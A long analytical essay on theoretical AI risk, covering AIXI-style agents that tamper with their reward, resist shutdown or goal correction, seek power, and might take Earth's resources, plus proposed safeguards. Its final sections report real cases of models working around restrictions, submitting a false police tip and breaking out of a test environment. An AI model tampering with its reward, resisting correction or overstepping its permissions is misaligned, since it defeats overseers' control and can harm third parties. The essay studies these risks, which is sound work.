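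Legg's record on dates gives much less support to his estimate of a 5 to 50 per cent chance of extinction. He forecast the date mainly from trends in computing and research, which cannot show what goals a superintelligent machine would have or whether its makers could control it. He was also less accurate about what would happen than about when, since the sudden jump to superintelligence in his Halloween scenario did not occur.

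Events will not test the range very well either. If people are still alive a year after human-level AI arrives, someone who said 5 per cent will have given that outcome a 95 per cent probability, and someone who said 50 per cent will have given it 50 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one. Extinction would favour the higher figure much more strongly, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

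Schmidhuber's dates also suggest that he and Legg could agree on the year and still disagree about whether to fear it. He expects cheap machines with the power of a human brain in about 2030, within a few years of Legg's date for minimal AGI, and he says that he welcomes the acceleration.

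## What has been proved about ideal agents, and whether it supports the fear

Since 2011, researchers in Switzerland, Canberra and elsewhere have studied mathematically what a human-level AI would do with its abilities. They start from AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, and add possibilities that the original theory left out, such as the agent falsifying its own observations, rewriting its goal or dying. They make a good case that an agent that only maximises its reward signal would take control of the signal if it could. The case that people would die as a result is weaker, because it needs further assumptions that nobody has proved.

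### A device that falsifies observations

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), written while Mark Ring was at IDSIA, describes four variants of AIXI that each have access to a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which can let the true observation through or replace it with anything the agent likes. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe that it does.

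An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. How sure it must be that the box exists depends on how well it does without it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Doing without it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world that has no box. So the agent switches to the box, at the latest, when

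$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is two-thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91 per cent if it earns 0.9. An agent that is better at the job switches later, but it avoids switching altogether only if honest work already earns the maximum.

Two of the other three agents also use the box:

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Shows itself a reward of 1 at every step |
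| Reaching a goal, judged by its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself a series that it can predict perfectly |
| Knowledge of its environment | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the box because it can learn nothing from a display it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general AI, in the sense that it would do what its designers built it to do. It could still harm people while learning about them, as Schmidhuber's curious machines could. Ring and Orseau also note that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box if its utility is the reward it observes, because using the box would increase that reward.

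Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In the simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show 0. A reward-seeking agent with a box already has all the reward it can get, so the only thing it can lose is its own code. Its best plan is therefore the same as an agent's that was built only to survive.

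This is the most worrying part of the paper for people. A human addict may become too ill to defend a supply of drugs, but this agent can still reason and observe the outside world. It would have reason to treat anyone who wanted to repair it as a threat. But Ring and Orseau do not prove all their results, so they call them "statements" supported by "arguments". The equivalence with a survival agent applies to an agent that already knows its environment. They also argue that a survival agent will sometimes stop exploring for good, to avoid the risk that an unfamiliar action will delete its code. Such an agent might hide instead of attacking anyone.

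Hutter was more worried about wireheading in his 2024 Sydney keynote than he had been in 2012, and Ring and Orseau's paper may help to explain why. He had expected AIXI to avoid wireheading because, like drug use, it would shorten life, but Ring and Orseau's agent gets the maximum reward and stays alert enough to protect itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi between 2012 and 2024, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

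The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed avoiding this problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its observations. Suppose a cleaning robot tapes a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. Its model still contains an untidy room, because it includes what the robot did to the camera, so the robot gains nothing from the photograph. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die using it. This is a fair reply, but designers still have the hard job of finding the room inside a model that the machine built for itself and specifying what counts as tidy.

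### Whether an agent would rewrite its goal

An agent could also change how it judges its observations, rather than the observations themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, one command would set the program's utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

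Suppose it now wins 60 per cent of its games, and would stop trying and win none after the change. Everitt and colleagues, who include Hutter, compare three designs:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future result by the utility function it will have at the time. It compares 1 with 0.6 and makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent judges by its current function but does not realise that the change would affect how it plays. It expects 0.6 either way, so it might make the change by accident.
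- A "realistic" agent judges by its current function and correctly predicts that it would stop trying. It compares 0 with 0.6 and leaves its goal alone.

In symbols, the hedonistic and realistic agents maximise the expected values of these two sums:

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}$$

Here u_t is the agent's utility function now, u_(k+1) is the one it will have after step k, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less. The hedonistic agent can raise its total by changing u, whereas the realistic agent's u stays fixed.

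Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every change it makes to itself will leave its behaviour optimal by its original goal. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal agent would not modify itself. The newer result covers all optimal agents, which makes it more useful for safety because designers cannot choose which one they get. It also agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine.

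This is reassuring only if the original goal is right. If the designers got the goal wrong and tried to correct it, the agent would resist. An agent that was supposed to learn its goal gradually might modify itself to stop learning, because learning would change what it was trying to achieve.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not cover tampering with observations. A realistic chess program would refuse to change its utility function but might still alter the chessboard program to make it report wins. An agent whose goal is to receive reward will keep that goal and still use the delusion box.

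Finally, the proof assumes an agent that chooses perfectly and knows how each change will affect it. An imperfect agent's errors could build up. If every rewrite preserved 99 per cent of what the designers wanted, only 37 per cent would remain after 100 rewrites.

### What death is worth to an agent

In 2012 Hutter thought that whether AIXI would kill itself depended on what it expected to happen afterwards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the answer can also depend on whether designers write rewards as positive or negative numbers.

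Some of the programs that AIXI treats as possible worlds eventually stop producing observations, so the probabilities it gives to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to one observation, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, since an agent that stops receiving observations can no longer act. They prove that a reward-maximiser treats death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 for ever.

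Suppose an agent expects a reward of −0.3 at every step and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. The rest of its life is worth

$$-0.3\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=\frac{-0.3}{1-0.9}=-3$$

Death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If its designers add 1 to every reward, it expects a reward of 0.7 per step, and its life is worth 0.7/0.1 = 7. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to live. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, because it raises the value of every option equally. Here it does, because death does not get the extra 1.

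Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards cannot be negative and the agent has some way to earn more than 0, it will never take an action that means certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so death is the worst thing that can happen to it. This gives a precise reason to expect such an agent to resist being switched off for good, but the reason depends on a convention about the range of rewards, which designers could change.

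Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety mechanism. A machine with negative rewards would work normally while it was too weak to destroy itself, because good work would keep its losses small. Once capable enough, it would destroy itself instead of becoming superintelligent. Nobody would have to specify in advance what counts as too intelligent, so there would be no rule for the machine to get round. They admit that a suicidal machine would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a hard design problem. It might, for instance, try to stop anyone from switching it on again.

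AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving makes it overconfident. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: that it is safe, and that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 steps those odds are about 1 in 200, even if the second hypothesis is true. Only its own death could correct this error, and it cannot learn from that. It can still believe in dangers it has avoided, such as that jumping off a cliff would kill it. But a machine that had survived many risky experiments would underestimate the risk of the next one, which could also kill people nearby.

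### The 2022 argument for catastrophe

Cohen, Hutter and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne extended the argument to the consequences for humanity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reward-maximising agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This claim is much stronger than any in Hutter's 2012 article.

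They ask the reader to imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and is always correct. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains that the box is magic in order to rule out a different problem, that people might misjudge how good the world is. He wanted to show that things could go wrong even if people never made that mistake.

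The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one matters, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent tries to make sure the camera always sees a 1.

The agent can never be quite certain of this, because asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera. It can always use more energy to make that a little less likely, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. If it won, people would have none left to live on.

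The argument needs six assumptions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises them, though it combines the second and third:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of possible explanations for its reward.
2. When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of finding out and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
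4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four together lead to tampering. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 a step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead. A one-step test gives up at most 0.6 and could gain 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If the agent gives the camera explanation even a 1 per cent chance, the expected gain is 4, well above the 0.6 it risks. At one chance in a million, the expected gain falls to 0.0004 and the test is not worthwhile. Designers could therefore block the argument by building in a strong enough bias against the camera explanation or by making the test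 sacrifice enough reward. Nobody knows how to build in such a bias reliably in a system that learns most of what it knows from data.

Many critics reject the premise that training with reward produces an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is better understood as shaping an agent's habits. Evolution in effect rewarded people for having children, but many people use contraception. A person can also refuse a drug that they know would feel wonderful, because it would harm their other aims. An agent might likewise understand exactly where its reward comes from and not care about getting it.

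A defender of the 2022 argument can reply that an agent that does well at many unfamiliar tasks must be using reward to work out what counts as success in each, and so acts like a reward-maximiser whatever its deeper motives. But an agent that wanted to win each game fairly would do equally well in training. The two would behave differently only once they had a chance to cheat, so good performance alone does not show which one the designers have built.

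The step from tampering to catastrophe is less secure. The fifth assumption infers that something is probably possible because it hasn't been proved impossible, which is generous to the agent. Attacking humanity could also endanger the camera, so the agent would attack only if it were confident of winning. The sixth assumption is the basis for that confidence, but it is a general rule drawn from games such as Go. An agent only somewhat more capable than people might do better by quietly guarding its camera and continuing to be useful.

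### Pessimistic and short-sighted agents

Hutter and his co-authors have also proposed designs that break one or more of these assumptions. One is a pessimistic agent, which keeps several models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst.

Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a 90 per cent chance. An ordinary reward-maximiser values covering the camera at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 it gets for honest work. A pessimist that still takes the box explanation seriously values covering the camera at 0 and keeps working honestly. It would not try the sheet of paper either, because in the worst case the test would only reduce its reward.

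An agent that never tries anything new cannot learn much, but in an environment with repeated chances of destruction, an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act optimally must end up destroyed or incapacitated. The pessimistic agent therefore has a human mentor, who takes over when none of its own plans looks good enough. Cohen and Hutter proved that it will eventually do about as well as the mentor or better. They also proved that designers can make it as unlikely as they want that the agent will be the first to cause any given kind of event, such as a disaster the mentor has never caused. However, a more cautious agent relies on the mentor for longer. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said that he was trying to get pessimistic agents to work in practice and that "something's not working".

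Another remedy is to give the agent only short-term goals. In the design that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer and gives it rewards. The agent cares only about its reward in the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Outside help would therefore arrive too late to earn it more reward, so it has no reason to seek power in the outside world, though it might still flatter or deceive the operator. The guarantee applies only in the long run, once the agent has learned how its reward works, and it fails if the room is not really sealed.

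Developers of language models commonly use a third safeguard, which is to train a model with reward but penalise it for straying too far from an earlier model that predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proves that this can fail if the agent is capable enough. In a new situation, the predictor's uncertainty about what a person would do leaves some probability on many strange actions. If it gives one of them a chance of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for that action is only about 10 bits. An agent that expected a large reward would accept the penalty, and might even create a new situation to keep the penalty small. The paper suggests that the agent should instead avoid anything the trusted person might not do. This is close to pessimism, and it also makes the agent more cautious.

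### How closely AIXI resembles a real machine

Most of these results are about agents that nobody could build. AIXI is incomputable, and Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every real agent to behave like AIXI. A program with limited computing power might not detect that it could control its reward, or might detect this but be unable to find a way to do it.

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on, a limit that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A real machine's processor is in the same world as its camera and its operators, and any of them can affect the others. AIXI cannot represent this properly, because it models only computable worlds, and no computable world can contain AIXI. The work on delusion boxes, self-modification and death gets around the problem by adding one kind of interaction between the agent and the world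 at a time.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter list further extensions, including ones for agents that copy themselves and for groups of agents. They also point out that the theory assumes agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, whereas a real machine might have to bet on the 50th digit of π before it has time to calculate it. By 2025 theorists were studying versions of AIXI that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as one more uncertain part of the world. This is a better model of a real machine among other machines, but an agent of this kind that maximises reward still has the same motive to control its reward.

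A more awkward problem is that AIXI's initial beliefs, like the universal intelligence score, depend on the choice of reference machine, or programming language. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any routine for ever, as long as the routine keeps earning some reward.

Suppose the routine earns 0.3 a step and a better plan would earn 1. The language makes it very easy to describe a world in which any departure from the routine leads to a reward of 0 for ever, so AIXI initially gives that world an 80 per cent chance. It therefore values the better plan at only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than 0.3, and sticks to the routine. Because it never departs from the routine, it never discovers its mistake. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally does not apply here, because it covers only sets of environments in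 which some agent can learn to do well, and no agent can do that in every world where a single mistake may be irreversible.

A perverse choice of programming language could therefore make AIXI either never touch the delusion box or do nothing else. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already believes in the box, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne by assuming that it has no strong bias. They can show what a reward-maximiser would do once it understood its situation, but not that it would come to understand it. This may matter little in practice, because ordinary programming languages contain no such dogmas and a model trained on much of the internet already has information about how people train AI systems with reward.

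### Evidence from trained models

Training may not produce reward-maximisers at all. Programs have exploited badly designed rewards. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* mentions agents that scored well in a simulator by exploiting its errors, and systems that chose links on social media to get more clicks and affected users in ways their designers never wanted. But these programs may have learned habits that led to reward without having any idea of reward, let alone a plan to control it.

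In ordinary training, earning reward and doing what people want usually lead to the same behaviour. To see which one a model pursues, researchers have to separate the two, as the sheet of paper separates the box from the camera. Even a model that pursued reward would not necessarily behave like the agent in the 2022 argument, because training episodes end and a model gains nothing in training by securing its reward for years ahead. In that respect, current training is closer to the short-sighted design than to AIXI.

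## Whether superintelligent machines would leave humans alone

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent machines to look for resources in space, while Hutter thinks that if computers spread outward, people will have to compete with them for matter. The two men disagree about whether machines that are indifferent to people would leave them enough to live on. Legg thinks a machine that wanted to get rid of people would succeed, but this does not settle the disagreement, because neither forecast depends on machines being hostile.

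### Machines that start with what is nearby

Schmidhuber's forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2011 statement to Kruel that the "laws of physics and the availability of physical resources" would eventually determine which AIs multiply and dominate. Machines will start on Earth, so its metal, water and electricity are the first resources they can reach. Machines that use these resources will get a head start on any that do not.

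Suppose two equal groups of self-copying factories each double in size every year. One group starts building on Earth at once, while the other spends three years travelling to the asteroid belt. When the second group arrives, the first is eight times as large, and it keeps that lead while it has room to grow. If the first group began with a million tonnes of machinery, it would need about 52 years to use up the planet. Waste heat would slow it down long before then, which gives machines a reason to leave. But electronics tolerate higher temperatures than people do, so Earth would become too hot for people first.

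Space does have advantages. A rocket has to reach about 11 kilometres a second to escape from Earth, but only about half a kilometre a second to escape from Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. Space also has no clouds to block sunlight and, in most orbits, no night. Schmidhuber could reasonably say that the machines that leave will eventually outnumber those that stay. That would not be enough to protect people, because the machines that stayed could take over the Earth even if they were a tiny fraction of those in the galaxy. Machines can also expand into space without giving up the Earth.

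This reasoning assumes that many machines compete. But Schmidhuber also thought that an AI might well become massively superhuman within hours or days, and a reader commenting under *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* pointed out that the first one to do so could take over before it had any serious rivals. Another reader replied that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into all sorts of practical obstacles. If one machine did win outright, competition would no longer decide which goals survive, and people's fate would depend on what that machine wanted.

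### What sparing the Earth would cost

The best argument for Schmidhuber's side is that people need very little. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance to the Earth, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius R. The share that reaches us is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{6.4\times 10^{6}}{2\times 1.5\times 10^{11}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

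with both lengths in metres. That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Suppose that machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell, and left a gap for the Earth. They would lose as much energy in a year as if the Sun had gone out for a seventieth of a second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this argument in the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was replying to people who want AI developed as fast as possible and who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. He compared leaving a gap in the shell around the Sun for Earth's sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford to send the money, but he won't,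 because doing so would serve none of his purposes. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with no interest in people would likewise do slightly better by closing the gap.

The comparison has a weakness. Arnault has to refuse most requests, since giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than three times his fortune. Humanity would be making a single request, to keep something it already had. A man with ordinary sympathies might well pay $77 to save a species. But this objection depends on those sympathies, and Yudkowsky is talking about a machine that has none.

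He also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that cared about people could look after them even in a small solar system, so the size of the solar system has little bearing on the argument.

Yudkowsky must also explain why any machine would want all the sunlight when a few gigawatts might be enough. His short answer is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This resembles Hutter's evolutionary argument, except that companies do the selecting. Yudkowsky adds that an AI designed to be lazy might find it easiest to build an ambitious one to do its work. The unambitious agents Hutter described in Sydney might do the same, unless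 their designers also gave them a reason not to.

The sunlight figure may also be much too low, depending on what the machines need:

| What the machines would have to leave alone | What they would give up |
|---|---|
| The light that falls on Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output |
| A gap halfway to the Sun, wide enough to keep the whole Sun in view | About 5.5 parts in a million of its output |
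| The Earth's matter, compared with all the planets | About 0.2 per cent |
| The Earth's matter, compared with the four rocky planets | About half |
| The Sun itself | Nearly all the matter within four light years |

The gap has to be so large because the Sun is over 100 times as wide as the Earth, though more collectors further out could catch the light that misses the Earth. The rocky planets matter because the giant planets are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are little use for building factories.

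The last row comes from *On Eating the Sun* (2025), an essay that draws on a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd. He found that the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Machines that approached that limit might prefer to take the Sun apart instead of letting it shine. They could still light the Earth artificially, which would use about two kilograms of matter a second if they converted it to light perfectly. That is also a tiny share of their resources, but a machine would have to choose to do it, whereas the Sun shines on the Earth by default.

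### Reasons to pay the cost

A machine has reason to leave people what they need if

$$B<T+C+V$$

B is what the machine would gain by taking those resources, T is what it could gain by trading with people instead, C is what it expects to lose by attacking, and V is the value it places on people being alive. The sunlight calculation shows only that B could be very small. Yudkowsky's reply depends on T, C and V adding up to less than B.

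David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is a well-known economic argument that T is always above zero. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries. One needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, and the other needs ten hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, the faster one works 26 hours and the slower one works 50. If the faster country instead trades 30 extra buns for 15 hot dogs, they get the same food in 25 and 45 hours. Both gain, even though the slower country is worse at making both foods.

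Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, but a superintelligence could also take people's land. Suppose people could use a patch of sunlight to make goods worth 1 to the machine, while the machine could use it to make goods worth 100. It would gain at most 1 from trade and 100 from taking the sunlight, minus the value of the resources used in the attack. Cars replaced horses in a similar way, because the horses' labour was no longer always worth the hay they ate. Trade would protect people better in the early years, while machines still needed them to run mines and power stations.

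The machine might also leave humans alone out of caution. Suppose it saw one chance in a billion that wiping out humanity would make it lose half of its future, perhaps because a stronger being disapproved or because its makers were secretly testing it. Its expected loss would be 5 parts in ten billion of its future, slightly more than the sunlight is worth.

But caution can also give a machine reason to act against people. If leaving them free carried a one-in-a-billion chance that they would build a rival superintelligence that took away half of the machine's future, the machine would have just as much reason to stop them. It might do this by disarming people, without killing them. But even a machine that needed nothing from the Earth could see humans as a threat.

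Schmidhuber's main candidate for V is curiosity, which would fade as machines ran out of things to learn about people. The timing helps his argument a little, because the machines would be most curious at the beginning, when the Earth made up a large share of the resources they could reach. By the time they were bored, that share might be tiny, though never zero.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that machines might care about people at least slightly. If sparing humans only meant giving up the Earth's sunlight, a machine would need to give people just a billionth of the weight it gives everything else. Systems trained on human writing could plausibly pick up that much concern. But it would not be enough if the machine wanted the Earth's rock while still confined to the inner solar system, because sparing the Earth could then mean giving up half of everything within reach.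 A machine with a little concern for humans might also keep only a few of them, or a simulation. Training could presumably make a machine slightly cruel as well as slightly kind.

### Theorems about keeping options open

All of these estimates depend on the machine's goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues looked for a tendency that holds for most goals.

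Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to one final state or right to a choice of three. If the four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible orders, and in 18 of them the best state is on the right. An agent that knows where the rewards are will therefore go right in three-quarters of the cases, even though it gets no reward for having more options.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leads to a copy of every option another choice offers, plus others, then keeping the larger set of options is optimal for at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, so a far-sighted optimal agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals. Money and computing power often open up more options too, but this has to be checked for each environment.

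The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent understands it completely and always chooses optimally, and that the agent's goals depend only on which states it reaches. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many agents that do not choose optimally. The restriction on goals matters more, because the tendency can disappear if goals can also depend on the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Each choice may then lead to equally many possible histories.

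Another problem is that developers do not pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals shows little about the goals that training produces. Turner has criticised people who use the paper as evidence about trained systems. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they lean towards keeping their desires and having more choices later, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

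The theorems do not clearly favour destroying the Earth either. Turning a living planet into computers would be hard to undo, so an agent that wanted to keep its options open might preserve the Earth for a while. It would have a stronger reason to make sure nobody on Earth could switch it off. The theorems therefore support the fear that people would lose power more than the fear that they would die.

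### What present systems do

AI agents already get round barriers that people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

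In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

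Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than some earlier ones. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

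Yudkowsky's essay uses an older example, from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training AI to solve harder problems also trains it to try harder to get past obstacles.

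These cases support one part of Hutter's argument, that an agent can override people's wishes without being hostile to them. They give much less support to the prediction that machines will compete with people for resources. Claude was trying to finish limited tasks people had given it, and the four kinds of behaviour in the October report are ways of getting past an obstacle, not of building up wealth or computing power for later. In the security tests, the models also had some reason to think that no real organisation would be harmed.

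In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction is useful because a system that breaks rules to finish a job may stop once the job is done, whereas Hutter's machines would keep looking for more resources.

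### Observations that would favour each side

Hutter's view would gain support if agents kept acquiring money or computing power after they had enough for their tasks. The evidence would be stronger if many agents competed over a long period and the acquisitive ones displaced the rest, even though their makers had not asked them to expand. If agents with modest goals competed successfully, or could restrain the others using few resources, his evolutionary argument would look weaker.

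Researchers could also test Yudkowsky's $77 comparison directly. They could let an agent share a budget with a weaker program that stops working if the agent takes its share, and gradually shrink that share. An agent that took the share even when it was only a millionth of the total would behave as Yudkowsky predicts. An agent that consistently left it alone, even when it believed that nobody was watching and that the weaker program could do nothing for it, would support the hope that machines will care slightly. The result would be less informative for agents that still depended on people, since they could have other reasons to behave well.

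Schmidhuber's forecast also depends on where the machines' industry grows. If most new computing and power generation moves into space while people can still control it, later machines will have less reason to take resources from the Earth. If data centres and robot factories keep taking a larger share of the Earth's electricity, water and land, machines and people will be competing for them before any machine can leave.

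## Whether safety can be worked out before the machine exists

If the behavior of superintelligent machines depends on their goals, the obvious precaution is to get the goals right before building the machines. Kruel asked his experts whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build general AI. The Singularity Institute thought they should. Legg replied that nobody could do the work properly without knowing how the machine would function. Schmidhuber thought that even a good theory would not stop people from building unfriendly machines. Hutter does not appear in Kruel's series, but he assumes in his research that mathematicians can usefully start immediately.

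### The case for a theory first

The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, did not trust ordinary testing. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. His example was an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices and make that happiness their goal. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. A much more powerful machine with the same goal might cover everything within reach with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, and its makers would discover the mistake too late to correct it.

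Yudkowsky also thought that anyone hoping to solve the problem would need years of full-time study first, so they could not wait until the danger was close.

The Institute wanted proof because a self-improving machine might rewrite itself thousands of times, and small errors in its goal could build up. A proof that every rewrite preserved the goal would remove that risk, unless the proof's assumptions were wrong.

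Legg argued on his blog in 2006 that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly. There is a mathematical obstacle to such a proof, since no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. A household robot might, for example, be programmed to check the whole numbers one by one for some rare property, and to attack its owner if it finds a number that has it. To prove the robot safe, somebody would have to prove that no such number exists, and no single method settles all questions of that kind.

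But designers do not have to judge every possible program. An engineer who wants a chip that multiplies chooses a layout she understands well enough to prove correct, and ignores the countless layouts about which she could prove nothing. This is a good answer to the general objection, but it does not show that a design simple enough for such proofs could also be highly intelligent. It also leaves open how to write "friendly" as a formula.

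### Legg's chicken and egg

Legg told Kruel in 2011 that there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He asked how anyone could make something safe without properly understanding it. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

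This complaint is slightly surprising from someone who had published a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it, but the definition covers only what an agent achieves, not how the agent works. An engineer can measure an aircraft's speed without knowing whether it has propellers or jets, but must know which in order to work out how the engines might fail.

One reader of the interview objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it. Researchers could study a whole class of designs, check that the class was safe, and only then start building within it. That would be the right order if understanding came first, but in machine learning it has usually come after building. Researchers found out what large language models could do mostly by training them and looking at the results.

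In a 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*, Legg had already described how he would handle the problem. He thought the Singularity Institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a design it could prove correct. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed that the Institute become a kind of venture capital company for AGI, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and taking on others with new ideas. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team began to make serious progress. Everyone would then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

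The plan is attractive because the safety researchers would be working on the machine that mattered. But it is biased against careful teams, because the parent organisation would drop teams for slow progress, and a team that stops to check its work will look slow.

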